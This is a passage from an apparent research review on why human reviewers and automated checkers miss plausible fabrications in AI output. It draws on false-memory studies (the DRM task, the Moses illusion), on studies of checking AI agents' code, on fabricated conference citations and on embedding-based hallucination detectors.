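These results may mean that fluent, coherent fabrications don't trigger the process people use to check facts, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. That would fit the idea that an expected detail gives a reviewer no reason to look again. But the missing response may also just mean that the person didn't remember the relevant part of the picture. Someone who never noticed how many cups were on the table has no memory that the word "four" could contradict, whether four cups would be normal or bizarre.

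The recordings are also less informative about misses than about catches. Each participant missed only about seven fabrications, so the average response to them is noisy. The study could reliably detect only medium or large differences, so it could have failed to detect a small response to missed fabrications.

Implausible fabrications would have helped to separate the two readings, but the researchers screened them out. They wanted each false sentence to be wrong only about its picture, so they had GPT-4 check whether any violated common sense. A photograph of a kitchen could come with an invented kettle, but presumably not an invented giraffe. If people had always caught the giraffe but often missed the kettle, poor memory for the picture would be a less convincing explanation.

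### Checking an agent's work

Reviewers increasingly have to check whole pieces of work by AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. Some of the agent's results were correct, some failed visibly, and others had a silent defect, meaning they were wrong but looked fine.

Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, or never ran a test that could have exposed the fault. Others had the evidence but misinterpreted it. In a preliminary study with 12 people, users recognised only in retrospect that they had accepted plausible results without evaluating them thoroughly.

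The difference between silent defects and visible failures only roughly matches the difference between believable and absurd fabrications, because users don't have to judge whether anything is wrong when a program visibly fails. A test of the central hypothesis would need two silent defects, one of a kind that programmers expect and one that would seem odd to them.

Unlike the medical trainees, these participants could check the output directly, but they still missed defects because they didn't run the right checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar result from three studies in which people checked an agent's work using a record of its steps. When the record was long and interspersed with summaries, participants missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.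 With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### Forgetting where a claim came from

A false claim can influence people even if they never consciously accept it as fact. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered studies, with 295 and 242 participants, in which people chose a medication after reading standardised information and receiving a reply from an AI. The researchers varied how severe the fabrications in that reply were.

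In the first study, stronger fabrications changed how people understood one of the risks and how much weight they gave to how quickly and how long a drug works. They also made people more likely to confuse the sources of what they had learned, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism. In the second study, participants talked through their decision. Those who had received stronger fabrications used more of the false material in their reasoning, questioned it less and relied less on the original evidence. The effects on what they later told others were more limited.

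This seems to contradict Nahar and colleagues, whose participants rejected blatant fabrications more often than subtle ones, but the two studies probably made their fabrications stronger in different ways. A secret kept by space agencies gives readers a reason to doubt an answer, but a large fabrication can be more convincing than a small one if, like an invented mechanism, it helps the rest of the story make sense. Nahar's participants also explicitly judged each answer, while the medication studies measured influence and memory, so a person in those studies could have doubted a claim and still used it.

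According to the activation-monitoring account, a similar confusion causes false memories in the DRM task. In the medication studies, though, people had actually read the false claim and forgotten where.

In an online study of 101 people, Geiger and Erdfelder used a method called "Who said what?", which tests whether people remember the kind of author behind each statement. Participants were poor at recalling whether a human or an AI had written what they read. Anyone who reviews from memory may therefore mistake a detail the AI invented for part of the source.

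### Invented references in published papers

Reviewers also miss fabrications in real peer review. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 fabricated citations in about 50 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in AI. Several experts had reviewed each paper. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, but academic researchers have found the same problem elsewhere. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe searched two years of papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on language technology, and found nearly 300 that cited at least one work that doesn't seem to exist. Most of those papers were from 2025.

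Ansari sorted the 100 NeurIPS citations by type. About two thirds were entirely invented, and roughly a quarter mixed correct details with false ones. A few used a real link or identifier from a different work, and a couple still contained placeholders. Ansari argues that the citations survived review because they combined several believable features, such as a title that suited the subject and an identifier that made the citation look checkable.

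The placeholders suggest a simpler explanation. Probably nobody read those entries, because a reviewer who did would have seen at once that they were unfinished. The same may be true of the more convincing citations. Looking up a title takes under a minute, and a search for a work that doesn't exist finds nothing, however well the title suits the paper. Plausibility would matter a great deal if reviewers had searched only for titles that looked odd, but not at all if they skipped the whole list.

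The conference's organisers said they had told reviewers to flag hallucinations, and that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. That is a fair point about the science, but a reviewer who agrees has little reason to spend an evening looking up fifty references.

We can't calculate a miss rate from these cases, because any fabricated citation that a reviewer caught would have led to a correction or a rejection, and so wouldn't appear in a sample of accepted papers. Nobody knows how many fabrications reviewers caught, or whether those looked stranger than the ones they missed.

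### Other reasons people miss errors

People miss errors even when errors are common, but they may also stop looking when errors are rare. In experiments on the Moses illusion, people caught a smaller share of the errors when there were fewer of them. Biro and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the doctors missed errors, since most of the drafts contained none.

| Reviewers | What they could check against | Items with an error | Errors missed |
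|---|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care doctors | The patient's message | 22% | About 67% |
| 137 medical trainees | Own knowledge | 50% | 74% |
| 419 people online | Own knowledge | 67% | 71% (subtle), 47% (blatant) |
| 27 people in the EEG study | Memory of a picture | 50% | About 12% |

The trainees accepted most of the faulty responses even though half of all the responses were faulty. Rare errors may well be harder to catch in daily work, but people evidently miss many even when errors are common. None of these four studies varied the number of errors, so they can't show how much it affects detection.

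Trust in AI probably explains some of the misses. Of the 20 doctors, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use, according to Medical Economics. The group had too few sceptics to show whether they caught more errors. Nahar and colleagues have better evidence because they warned half of their participants that the answers might contain inaccurate information. The warning raised detection from 48% to 57% for blatant fabrications and from 25% to 32% for subtle ones, so people who saw it still missed about two thirds of these. They rated accurate answers just as highly as people who saw no warning, so the warning seems to have improved their judgement without making them suspicious of everything.

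The trainees' errors are also hard to attribute to a habit of relying on AI, because about half the trainees were unfamiliar with it and 35% had never used it. They may still have assumed that a confident explanation was correct, as they might with a textbook. Some trust is reasonable, because an AI that is usually right is useful. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging with such an AI, concludes that it isn't easy to give them help that improves their judgement.

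Lack of time is a plausible cause of missed errors in a busy clinic, and Biro and colleagues mention burnout and workload among their explanations. But none of these experiments compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. Nahar's participants spent about 13 minutes on 18 short answers, or about 43 seconds on each, which is long enough to read an answer twice. In the agent studies, an interface that helped people find errors faster did not make them meaningfully more accurate. If time had been the main obstacle, people would probably have used the minutes they saved to find more errors.

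Ignorance is a more serious problem for the central hypothesis, at least where people had no source to check. A trainee who doesn't know the correct treatment, or a member of the public who doesn't know the answer to a trivia question, can judge the answer by little except how it sounds. That could make plausibility matter more, but they might also guess.

This explanation is weaker for the doctors, who surely knew about blood clots and ketoacidosis. Biro and colleagues also suggest that doctors may fail to consider other diagnoses when the AI's answer seems plausible, which fits this case better and is close to the central hypothesis. To test this, the researchers could have written a second version of the ketoacidosis draft with an equally wrong but far less likely diagnosis, such as altitude sickness in Baltimore, and counted how many doctors sent that version.

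## Does false-memory research predict which fabrications reviewers miss?

None of the experiments on AI review measured how strongly the context suggested each error, so for now, predicting which fabrications reviewers will miss requires extrapolating from research on false memory and reading. That research probably applies fairly well to reviewers who have read the source and put it away. When the source is open, it applies only if reviewers are less likely to check the source for details they expect.

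### Six predictions

| Prediction | Laboratory basis | Reviewer working from memory | Reviewer with the source open | Evidence from AI output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss a false detail more often when the context suggests it more strongly | Good for word lists; closer substitutes also fool more readers in the Moses illusion | Should hold | Holds if expected details prompt fewer checks | People miss subtle fabrications more than blatant ones, but nobody measured association |
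| They miss it more often when more cues support it | False recall rises with the number of associated words | Should hold, unless the cues also make the source easier to remember | Holds if well-supported details prompt fewer checks | None that tests it directly |
| They miss it more often when they read the source longer ago | Good over seconds, mixed over days | Should hold at first | Little effect | No study varied the delay |
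| Warnings help only a little | Warnings shrink the DRM illusion but don't remove it | Small gain, perhaps with more false alarms | Larger gain if the warning makes people check | A warning raised detection of subtle fabrications from 25% to 32% |
| Expertise helps with contradictions but can supply false details | Experts miss fewer errors in their field; football fans "remember" more absent team names | Could go either way | Should help, if experts check | Doctors missed two thirds of the errors in drafts, but the study had no novices |
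| Reviewers feel sure about the false details they accept | High confidence in the DRM task, slightly lower in the Moses illusion | Should hold | Confidence would discourage checking | Mixed |

The prediction about association has the best laboratory support, though the support is stronger for recall than for recognition, which is closer to reviewing.

More cues for a fabricated detail may make reviewers either more or less likely to miss it. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (Coburn, Dogra and colleagues, 2021) reviews 40 articles on how DRM memories change over time. In one study it describes, people falsely recalled the missing word less often when the list words had many links to one another, apparently because they remembered the real words better. In another, lists with few such links produced more false memories a week later. If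 an article mentions an early start, a staff shortage and a missed break, all three details suggest overtime, which could make a fabricated mention of it easier to miss. But if those details also make a memorable story, a reviewer may recall it well enough to notice that overtime wasn't part of it.

Campoy, Linde and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of delay in *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, the closest laboratory case to a reviewer who has just looked away from the source. They showed 190 students lists of only five words, such as "branch", "pine", "squirrel", "forest" and "leaves", then asked them to pick out the words they had seen from a set of eight. One of the eight was a related word missing from the list, in this case "tree". The students took the test either immediately or after spending 3, 9 or 27 seconds matching numbers.

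Students picked the missing word 12% of the time in the immediate test, 20% after 3 seconds and 28% after 27 seconds. Over the same interval, the rate at which they correctly picked words that were on the list fell from 93% to 80%, and they hardly ever picked an unrelated word. A reviewer looking back and forth between the source and the draft has to remember far more than five words.

The pattern is less clear over longer delays. Coburn and colleagues found that people's recall of the real words usually declines while their false recall of the missing word holds steady for up to three weeks. In recognition tests, some studies found the same difference and others found that both declined at a similar rate. A doctor who reads the notes in the morning and checks the summary in the afternoon will remember less of the notes, but may or may not have become more likely to accept details that weren't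 in them.

Campoy and colleagues had warned all their students that some of the words would be related to the list and might mislead them. Coburn and colleagues found only one experiment that gave warnings between two tests of the same lists. Explaining what the missing words were and how to avoid choosing them made no difference. Cautioning people against accepting words just because they were related reduced false recognition, but it also reduced correct recognition. A similar effect would be a poor result for a reviewer, who would accept fewer fabrications but also fewer true statements. The warning that Nahar and colleagues attached to AI answers in 2024 did not have this drawback, possibly because their participants could check the answers against their general knowledge, whereas someone who has forgotten a word list has nothing else to consult.

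It is hard to derive a single prediction about expertise from false-memory research, because knowledge can evidently lead people to a false detail as well as help them spot one. Coburn and colleagues report that adults often have more false memories than children in the DRM task, presumably because adults know more about how the words relate. The difference shrinks when researchers use lists suited to children.

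### When the reviewer can look

The main objection to applying this research to reviewers is that participants in the DRM task can't look back at the list, while a reviewer can often look at the source. If reviewers checked every claim, false-memory research would be irrelevant to them.

But many reviewers probably read the source once and then judge the draft from memory. Nobody seems to have counted them, but checking is tedious and people cut corners. In *Plausibility as Failure*, for instance, people evaluated AI answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let wrong but well-formed answers pass.

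All six predictions still apply to a reviewer who works this way. But someone who never read the source has no memory of it to fade or distort, so the prediction about delay doesn't apply to them, and the others need support from evidence other than word-list studies.

Research on the Moses illusion, which involves no studied list, has separately found effects of association, supporting words, warnings and expertise. It has also measured how confident people are when they miss the error. The five predictions on these topics therefore don't depend on memory for a list.

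Partial matching, the leading explanation of the illusion, would also explain why some reviewers don't check an expected detail against a source they have open. Survey answers fit this idea. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the people who had encountered fabrications said poor content quality was the main giveaway, and a few mentioned intuition or common sense. A well-written summary with an ordinary false detail gives reviewers neither signal.

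Still, neither body of research has tested whether readers with access to the source notice an invented addition that contradicts nothing they know, so the hypothesis is an extrapolation for that case.

An experiment with search results, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. In it, 560 people rated the accuracy of AI answers to general-knowledge questions from 1 to 5. Each person saw three accurate answers, three with a subtle fabrication and three with a blatant one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run the search themselves. About nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer.

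| Average rating (5 = completely accurate) | Answers only | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Blatant fabrication | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

The search results helped people reject both types of fabrication. But even with a correct answer usually on the screen, the average rating for subtle fabrications stayed above the midpoint of the scale. The gap between ratings for subtle and blatant fabrications didn't narrow either. It was 0.65 without search results, and 0.72 and 0.79 with them. As in the 2024 study, though, the subtle errors were also nearer the truth, which makes them harder to check as well as easier to believe.

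People were least confident about their ratings of the subtle fabrications, with or without search results. This looks unlike the DRM task, where people accept the missing word with high confidence. But the confidence averages include both people who believed a fabrication and people who rejected it, so we can't tell from them how confident the believers were.

### Why "false memory" is not one trait

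Another objection comes from memory research. If the DRM task measured a general weakness for false information, people who make many DRM errors should also be easy to mislead in other ways. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* (Ost, Blank and colleagues, 2013) tested this by comparing DRM errors with the misinformation effect, in which people adopt a false detail they heard or read after an event.

Researchers showed 120 students a silent two-minute security video of armed robbers in a jewellery shop. The students then studied and recalled five DRM word lists, which the researchers presented as an unrelated filler task. Next, the students either read a statement supposedly from another witness or discussed the robbery with someone secretly working for the researchers. Either way, each student received false information about three details, while three other details served as a comparison. After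 a recognition test for the word lists, the students took memory tests on the video and repeated them a week later.

Students accepted 68% of the missing words on the DRM recognition test and only 3% of unrelated new ones. They also adopted some of the false details about the robbery, and a warning a week later made no difference. But the two kinds of error were not correlated. Across 30 correlations between measures of one and measures of the other, the average was −.01. None was statistically significant, and the strongest, −.10, was in the wrong direction.

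A study can find no correlation because its measurements are poor. Ost and colleagues estimated that the noise in their scores would shrink any true correlation to 50–60% of its size. They had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .23 in those scores, which implies a true one of roughly .4. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong relationship, but it could have missed a weak one.

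A larger study since then, *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* (Devitt and Foster, 2025), found much the same. It compared DRM errors with errors caused by misinformation about a video of an electrician stealing. The two correlated at −.01 in younger adults and −.03 in older ones. The study also tested memory conjunction errors, in which someone who has studied "snowman" and "sandcastle" believes they also studied "sandman". Among the younger adults, these errors correlated with DRM errors at .39, but the correlation fell to .06 once the researchers subtracted each person's tendency to accept completely new words. The original correlation mostly reflected a general readiness to call words "old".

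These results make sense if the errors arise in different ways, because a person can then be weak at one task and good at the others. In the DRM task, people produce the missing word from their own associations. In a misinformation experiment, someone else supplies the false detail, and people may accept it because they trust the witness or forget where they read it. Older adults can also have trouble remembering which features belonged together, which would cause conjunction errors without making them more likely to falsely remember "sleep".

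This complicates the comparison with AI review, because a fabrication in a draft comes from outside the reviewer, as misinformation does. The overtime is already on the page, so the reviewer doesn't have to think of it. A DRM recognition test also shows people the missing word, but only after they have had the chance to think of it themselves.

*The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* provides some contrary evidence. It reports correlations of .23 to .38 between DRM errors and errors that the researchers had suggested, after controlling for age. The suggested details in that experiment were related in meaning to what people had seen, whereas Ost's team chose details that people remembered moderately well. Perhaps the two kinds of error overlap when the suggested detail is one people might have come up with on their own, as a schema-consistent fabrication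 would be. The correlations are modest, and that explanation needs a direct test.

### Which people, or which errors?

Unlike Ost's result, which is about people, the central hypothesis is about which errors reviewers miss. It predicts that they miss expected fabrications more often than surprising ones, which could be true even if the same reviewers don't do badly in the DRM task.

Suppose Ann makes many DRM errors and Ben makes few. When they review AI summaries, Ann misses 10% of the surprising fabrications and 30% of the expected ones, while Ben misses 30% and 60%. From their DRM scores, we would wrongly predict that Ann is the weaker reviewer. But both miss expected fabrications more often than surprising ones, so the hypothesis would still be right about which errors reviewers miss.

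Differences between word lists are large and fairly stable. Coburn and colleagues cite false recognition rates from 11% to 84% across 55 lists, and a list that produces many false recognitions in one half of a sample tends to do so in the other half. Differences between people are harder to measure. The DRM scores in Ost's study had an average reliability of .54, where 1 means no noise, partly because each person's score came from five lists, whereas each list's rate comes from many people. We can learn more from DRM research about which words people will accept than about who will accept them.

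This neither refutes nor supports the hypothesis. Supporting it would require comparing miss rates across errors, which a correlation across people doesn't do, whether it is zero or large.

Findings about people are still useful for choosing reviewers, though a DRM test would apparently be a poor way to choose them. If the results of Devitt and Foster carry over, readiness to accept or reject may be more consistent across tasks, so some reviewers will probably flag more of everything. Enjoying hard thinking doesn't seem to be enough to make someone a good reviewer either. In the search experiment, Nahar and colleagues found that people who enjoyed it were better at rejecting blatant fabrications but no better with subtle ones, and were more confident about their ratings of both.

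### Remembering the details

Some psychologists think false memories are a side effect of a useful ability to generalise from experience. If so, people who are good at seeing what events have in common should have more of them. *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* (Warner, Frank and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 202 young adults. Its results suggest what does protect people from false memories, at least in the DRM task.

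The researchers scored each person on memory for details, using four tests. People had to tell a hammer they had seen from a similar one, recognise particular faces, place an object's colour on a colour wheel, and say when they had seen a set of pictures. Four other tests measured generalisation. In two, participants sorted new faces or cartoon animals into families they had learned. In the other two, they had to infer a link between things that had never appeared together, such as coffee and cherries after learning that each went with a blanket.

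In the DRM task, with five lists of ten words, people falsely recalled the related word missing from the list 43% of the time. Those with better memory for details made this error less often (r = −.22). Those who generalised better also made it slightly less often (r = −.15), which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. When both scores were in one analysis, memory for details still predicted fewer errors (β = −0.19), but generalisation did not. Better generalisers did remember more of the listed words.

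The two scores correlated at .66, so an analysis of 202 people can't separate them well. Memory for details also accounted for only about 5% of the differences in false recall. But there is no sign that grasping the theme of a list makes people more error-prone.

If the same is true of review, reviewers would be at risk of missing fabrications when they remember only the general sense of a report and lose the particulars, such as when the ramp agent's shift began and ended. Grasping the general sense quickly wouldn't add to that risk, so reviewers wouldn't need to resist seeing the pattern. They would need to remember the details or, more realistically, keep the source at hand so they can look them up.

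Warner's study only compares people, so it can't show that attending to details prevents errors. Experiments that change how people study the words are better evidence. In *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm* by Huff, Bodner and Gretz (2020), some participants had to solve an anagram to find each word, which forced them to attend to it individually. They recognised more of the listed words than people who simply read the list, and accepted fewer false ones, both the missing word and other words with strong or weak links to the list.

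Reading for particulars should therefore help reviewers catch both expected and unexpected fabrications, though it may not close the gap in how often they catch each kind. It also won't catch everything. In *Context reinstatement increases true and false recognition of associated words*, the DRM illusion shrank but remained robust when people judged each word individually and then heard a warning that familiar background context could mislead them.

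### A model of accepting and rejecting

Researchers have long used different theories for different memory tasks. Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026), in *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, propose one model for the DRM task and two others in which people must tell studied items from similar ones. In this model, a person can accept a false item for two reasons. One is false recollection, a specific but mistaken memory of having encountered it. The other is false familiarity, a vague sense of having met it before. A person can also reject the item by remembering what was really there, which the researchers call recollection rejection. The chance of accepting a false item is

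P(accept) = R_f + (1 − R_f − R_r) × Φ(d'/2 − c)

R_f is the probability of false recollection, and R_r is the probability of recollection rejection. When neither happens, the person relies on familiarity. Here d' measures how much more familiar the false item feels than an unrelated new one, c is the person's reluctance to accept items, and Φ converts the result into a probability.

Parks and colleagues fitted the model to 20 sets of confidence ratings from 11 published studies, and it matched them closely. That alone isn't strong evidence, because each set contains only a few points and the model has several adjustable parameters. Better evidence is that the three processes changed separately. Telling people to reject items by recalling the original mainly increased recollection rejection. In a DRM study, words left off the list produced more false recollection and more false familiarity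 when they were more strongly related to it, but recollection rejection didn't change.

The last result matters for review because checking an open source, like recollection rejection, gives the reviewer definite grounds for rejecting a detail. In an invented example, a surprising fabrication has a 10% chance of being falsely recollected and, if it isn't, a 50% chance of feeling familiar enough to accept. For an expected fabrication, the chances are 20% and 70%.

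| Chance that the reviewer has definite grounds to reject | Surprising fabrication missed | Expected fabrication missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for both | 45% | 62% |
| 70% for both | 20% | 27% |
| 70% if surprising, 30% if expected | 20% | 55% |

If reviewers check expected and unexpected details equally often, opening the source reduces total misses and narrows the gap in misses between the two types. If reviewers are less likely to check details they expect, as the Moses illusion suggests, most of the gap comes from how often they check each type, and a large gap remains even with the source open.

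The DRM result favours the more optimistic case, because stronger association didn't make people worse at rejecting the missing word. But those participants had to judge every word on a test, while a reviewer can pass over a detail without considering whether it is false. The search experiment looks more like the pessimistic case, since the gap between subtle and blatant fabrications persisted even with the evidence on the screen. However, it recorded only ratings of whole answers, not whether people compared each detail with the search results. Parks and colleagues say that the model still needs testing on misinformation. Applying it to reviewers would also require a record of which claims they looked up, because a list of missed errors doesn't show whether a reviewer checked a detail badly or never checked it.

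## Do automated checkers miss the same errors?

An automated checker is software that reads a model's output and flags likely errors. It is most useful when it catches errors that people miss, so which errors it misses matters as much as how many. In an invented example, half of all fabrications are expected and half are surprising, and a reviewer misses 60% of the expected ones and 20% of the surprising ones. If a checker misses 40% of each type, and its misses within each type are unrelated to the reviewer's, the two together miss 24% of the expected fabrications and 8% of the surprising ones, or 16% overall.

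A checker that shares the reviewer's weakness would miss 20% of unexpected errors and 60% of expected ones. Its average miss rate is the same, but 4% of the unexpected errors and 36% of the expected ones would get past both reviewer and checker, or 20% overall. Nine in ten of the remaining errors would be expected ones. In the worst case, the checker misses exactly the errors that the reviewer misses, and the total stays at 40%.

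### Language models in the DRM task

Researchers have given language models the same word lists that fool people. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) showed six open models twelve DRM lists in one message, then asked about a single word in each of 168 more messages. They repeated this with 30 versions of the prompt and had the models answer without first reasoning in writing. In the human study that supplied the lists, people accepted 70% of the missing words.

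| Model | Missing words accepted | Other new words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2, 72B | 0% | 0% |

The larger models rarely made the error. The smallest Qwen model often did, but it accepted other new words just as often, so association didn't explain its errors. Only the small Gemma and Llama models showed something like the human illusion, and at a much lower rate than people do.

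GPT-4.1 showed a weak version of the effect. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) had it study 120 words from eight DRM lists, each made up of words related to one missing word. It recognised every studied word, but it also wrongly recognised 11.4% of the missing words, compared with 5.3% of other new words. They call this highly consistent with the human effect, which seems too strong because there were only eight missing words and two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, recognised none of them.

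Cao and colleagues ran another experiment that is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to check documents. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 made-up facts, each of which placed an object in a location, then asked it about the listed pairs and about false pairs that recombined the same objects and locations. The model accepted 17% of the false pairs when each object and location appeared in only one fact, and 53% when each appeared in twenty. It recognised at least 97% of the listed pairs in both cases.

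False alarms also rose from 13% to 65% as the conversation grew longer. So a model can have the whole record in its input and still accept a false statement made of familiar parts. The "100 passengers and 5 crew" mistake in RAGTruth is this type of error. But the made-up facts in the test had no meaning for the model to draw on, so the false alarms came from confusion between similar entries, not from the influence of a schema.

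### Matching by similarity and checking a record

Many automated checkers compare claims with a source using embeddings rather than a language model. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and works like a direction in space. Embedding models are trained to give texts with related meanings similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. These checkers flag a claim if it is not similar enough to the source.

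Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested this method on the DRM task in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They embedded the words of 24 lists and measured how close each missing word was to the words on its list. With the threshold set just high enough to reject every unrelated word, the method still accepted 14 of the 24 missing words (58.3%), close to the human rate of about 55%.

They see this match as a sign that false memories follow from organising information by meaning, whether in a brain or a computer. But the match depends on the embedding model. In a second paper, *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on several memory systems. A system that linked memories in a graph, using a different embedding model, accepted only 20.8% of the missing words. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with the word list in its prompt, accepted none.

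The second paper also includes a proof that adjusting the threshold can't solve the problem. Suppose every word on the list scores at least m above the threshold T, and the missing word's embedding lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the list words' embeddings. Then

score of the missing word ≥ T + m − δ

If every real list word scores above T + m, their average score does too. A missing word at distance δ from the average of the list words can score at most δ lower, so it passes if δ is smaller than m. Any threshold strict enough to reject the missing word must therefore also reject, or nearly reject, some real list words. The threshold in the experiment rejected ten missing words, so it presumably also rejected, or nearly rejected, some real words on those ten lists.

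The language model avoids the error because it has the list in its input word for word and can check whether "sleep" is there. It doesn't have to rely on similarity, which shows only that a word fits with the list. Reviewers who work from the gist of an article are in much the same position as the embedding system. They can do what the language model did by searching the article for "overtime".

A plain keyword search also rejected every missing word, but it is a poor checker because its results matched those of search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries. A checker that relied on keyword search would flag a summary for saying that the ramp agent "began before dawn", because the article says "5 a.m.".

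Lookup can also fail when a text contains many competing facts. Ray Barman and colleagues found that the same Qwen model could retrieve a fact almost perfectly from among fewer than 100 competing facts, but almost never from more than 200. Larger models can handle much longer texts, though GPT-4.1's trouble with recombined facts suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem. A DRM test also supplies the word to look up, whereas a checker looking for errors in a summary must first decide that "overtime" is worth looking up. None of these experiments tested that step.

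### Moses questions for machines

Early tests of the Moses illusion on language models are now mainly of historical interest. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) commissioned 50 new questions with a hidden error, such as where on their bodies whales have gills. They gave the questions to OpenAI's models and to people, and 64% of the people answered as if the question were sound. They report that, unlike earlier models, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned to avoid such errors.

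In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT on questions from research on people and got a much worse result. In one question, Snoopy the dog becomes a black and white cat. ChatGPT objected to 13% of questions with a close substitute like this, and to 17% of those with a more distant one, such as a mouse. People also object more often to distant substitutes, but the difference in ChatGPT was no longer reliable once the researchers left out questions that had appeared as examples in published papers. Vicuna, an open model of the time, objected to about 2% of either type.

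ChatGPT may have done well in one study and badly in the other because the two studies used different questions. The 2026 test by Hu and colleagues is a better guide to recent models. In that test, most set-ups stopped confusing similar scientists once the prompt included both profiles. Together with the DRM results, this suggests that association misleads models mostly when they have no record to check, or when the record is long and repetitive.

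### Harder medical fabrications

In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models detect fabrication. They had a Qwen model write a false answer to each of 10,000 medical questions with known answers. Three other models then tried to pick the true answer from each pair. A false answer counted as hard if it fooled all three, medium if it fooled two and easy if it fooled one.

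They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of false answers a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. The maximum score is 1, and a detector that flags everything scores .67 when half the answers are false.

| GPT-4o's F1 score | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working from its own knowledge | .844 | .758 | .625 |
| With the relevant background text | .947 | .880 | .811 |

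Without the text, GPT-4o did about as well on hard items as a detector that flags everything. Giving it the text helped most with the hard items and narrowed the gap between easy and hard items from .22 to .14. In the search experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the gap between blatant and subtle fabrications didn't narrow for people.

The comparison is loose because "hard" means that the answers fooled other models, and nobody showed them to people. GPT-4o mini was one of the three models that sorted the answers, so its low score on the hard ones (.446 without the text) partly reflects how they were chosen. GPT-4o wasn't one of the three, so its drop is better evidence that different models miss the same errors.

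Pandit and colleagues also looked for what makes a false answer hard to catch. They generated 50 false answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared each group with the true answer. Groups that fooled the models were only slightly closer to the true answer than groups that didn't, with an average cosine similarity of .715 compared with .696. This comparison doesn't show whether the false answers were what a reader would expect.

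The type of error made more difference. A small Qwen model caught 76.6% of the answers with invented evidence, but only 54% of those that left out essential information. The examples help explain the gap. One answer with invented evidence attributes a 99.7% success rate for knee surgery to "gold-infused" grafts. An incomplete answer about how penicillin treats strep throat states only that it kills bacteria, which is true.

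### Why swapped answers are a poor test

Similarity detectors can look excellent in a test with easy fabrications. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) built a detector that combined embeddings with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Sinha set the detector's threshold to catch about 95% of the fabrications in each of four test sets, then measured the share of correct answers it flagged by mistake (the false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate in signal detection).

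| Test set | Fabrications caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, responses by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval, false answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

On HaluEval, the detector caught nearly all the fabrications only because it flagged nearly every answer. Relaxing the threshold hardly helped, since the detector still flagged 90% of the correct answers when it caught only about 80% of the fabrications.

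Swapped answers are easy to detect because an answer to one question usually has little to do with the source for another. The ChatGPT answers stay on topic and use the right vocabulary, so their embeddings look like those of correct answers. The WikiBio figure deserves less weight than the others because 92% of its 238 texts contained errors, leaving at most about 20 correct ones to test for false positives.

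Sinha also gave GPT-4o mini 200 HaluEval answers and asked whether each was faithful to its source document. The model flagged only 7% of the correct answers. The paper presents this as proof that reasoning can solve the task, but GPT-4o mini also missed a third of the fabrications. These rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 1.9 and a criterion (c) of about 0.5, so the model distinguished true answers from false ones fairly well but leaned somewhat toward judging answers faithful. Sinha estimates that embeddings with a similar catch rate would flag about 78% of the correct answers, which is no better than guessing.

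### False answers by a person and by a model

Most test sets contain errors that a model wrote on request, and those may differ from the errors models make by accident. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), a person without expertise instead answered 212 questions from memory, on subjects from medicine to programming, writing something plausible when they didn't know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a deliberately false answer to each question.

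For each pair of a true and a false answer, Marín counted the false one as detected if the true one was closer to the question in meaning. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across four embedding models, this method detected 69–78% of the person's false answers and 73–76% of Claude's, but 88–97% of those in a sample from HaluEval, the standard test set. So the person's errors and Claude's were about equally hard to detect, and both were much harder to detect than those in HaluEval.

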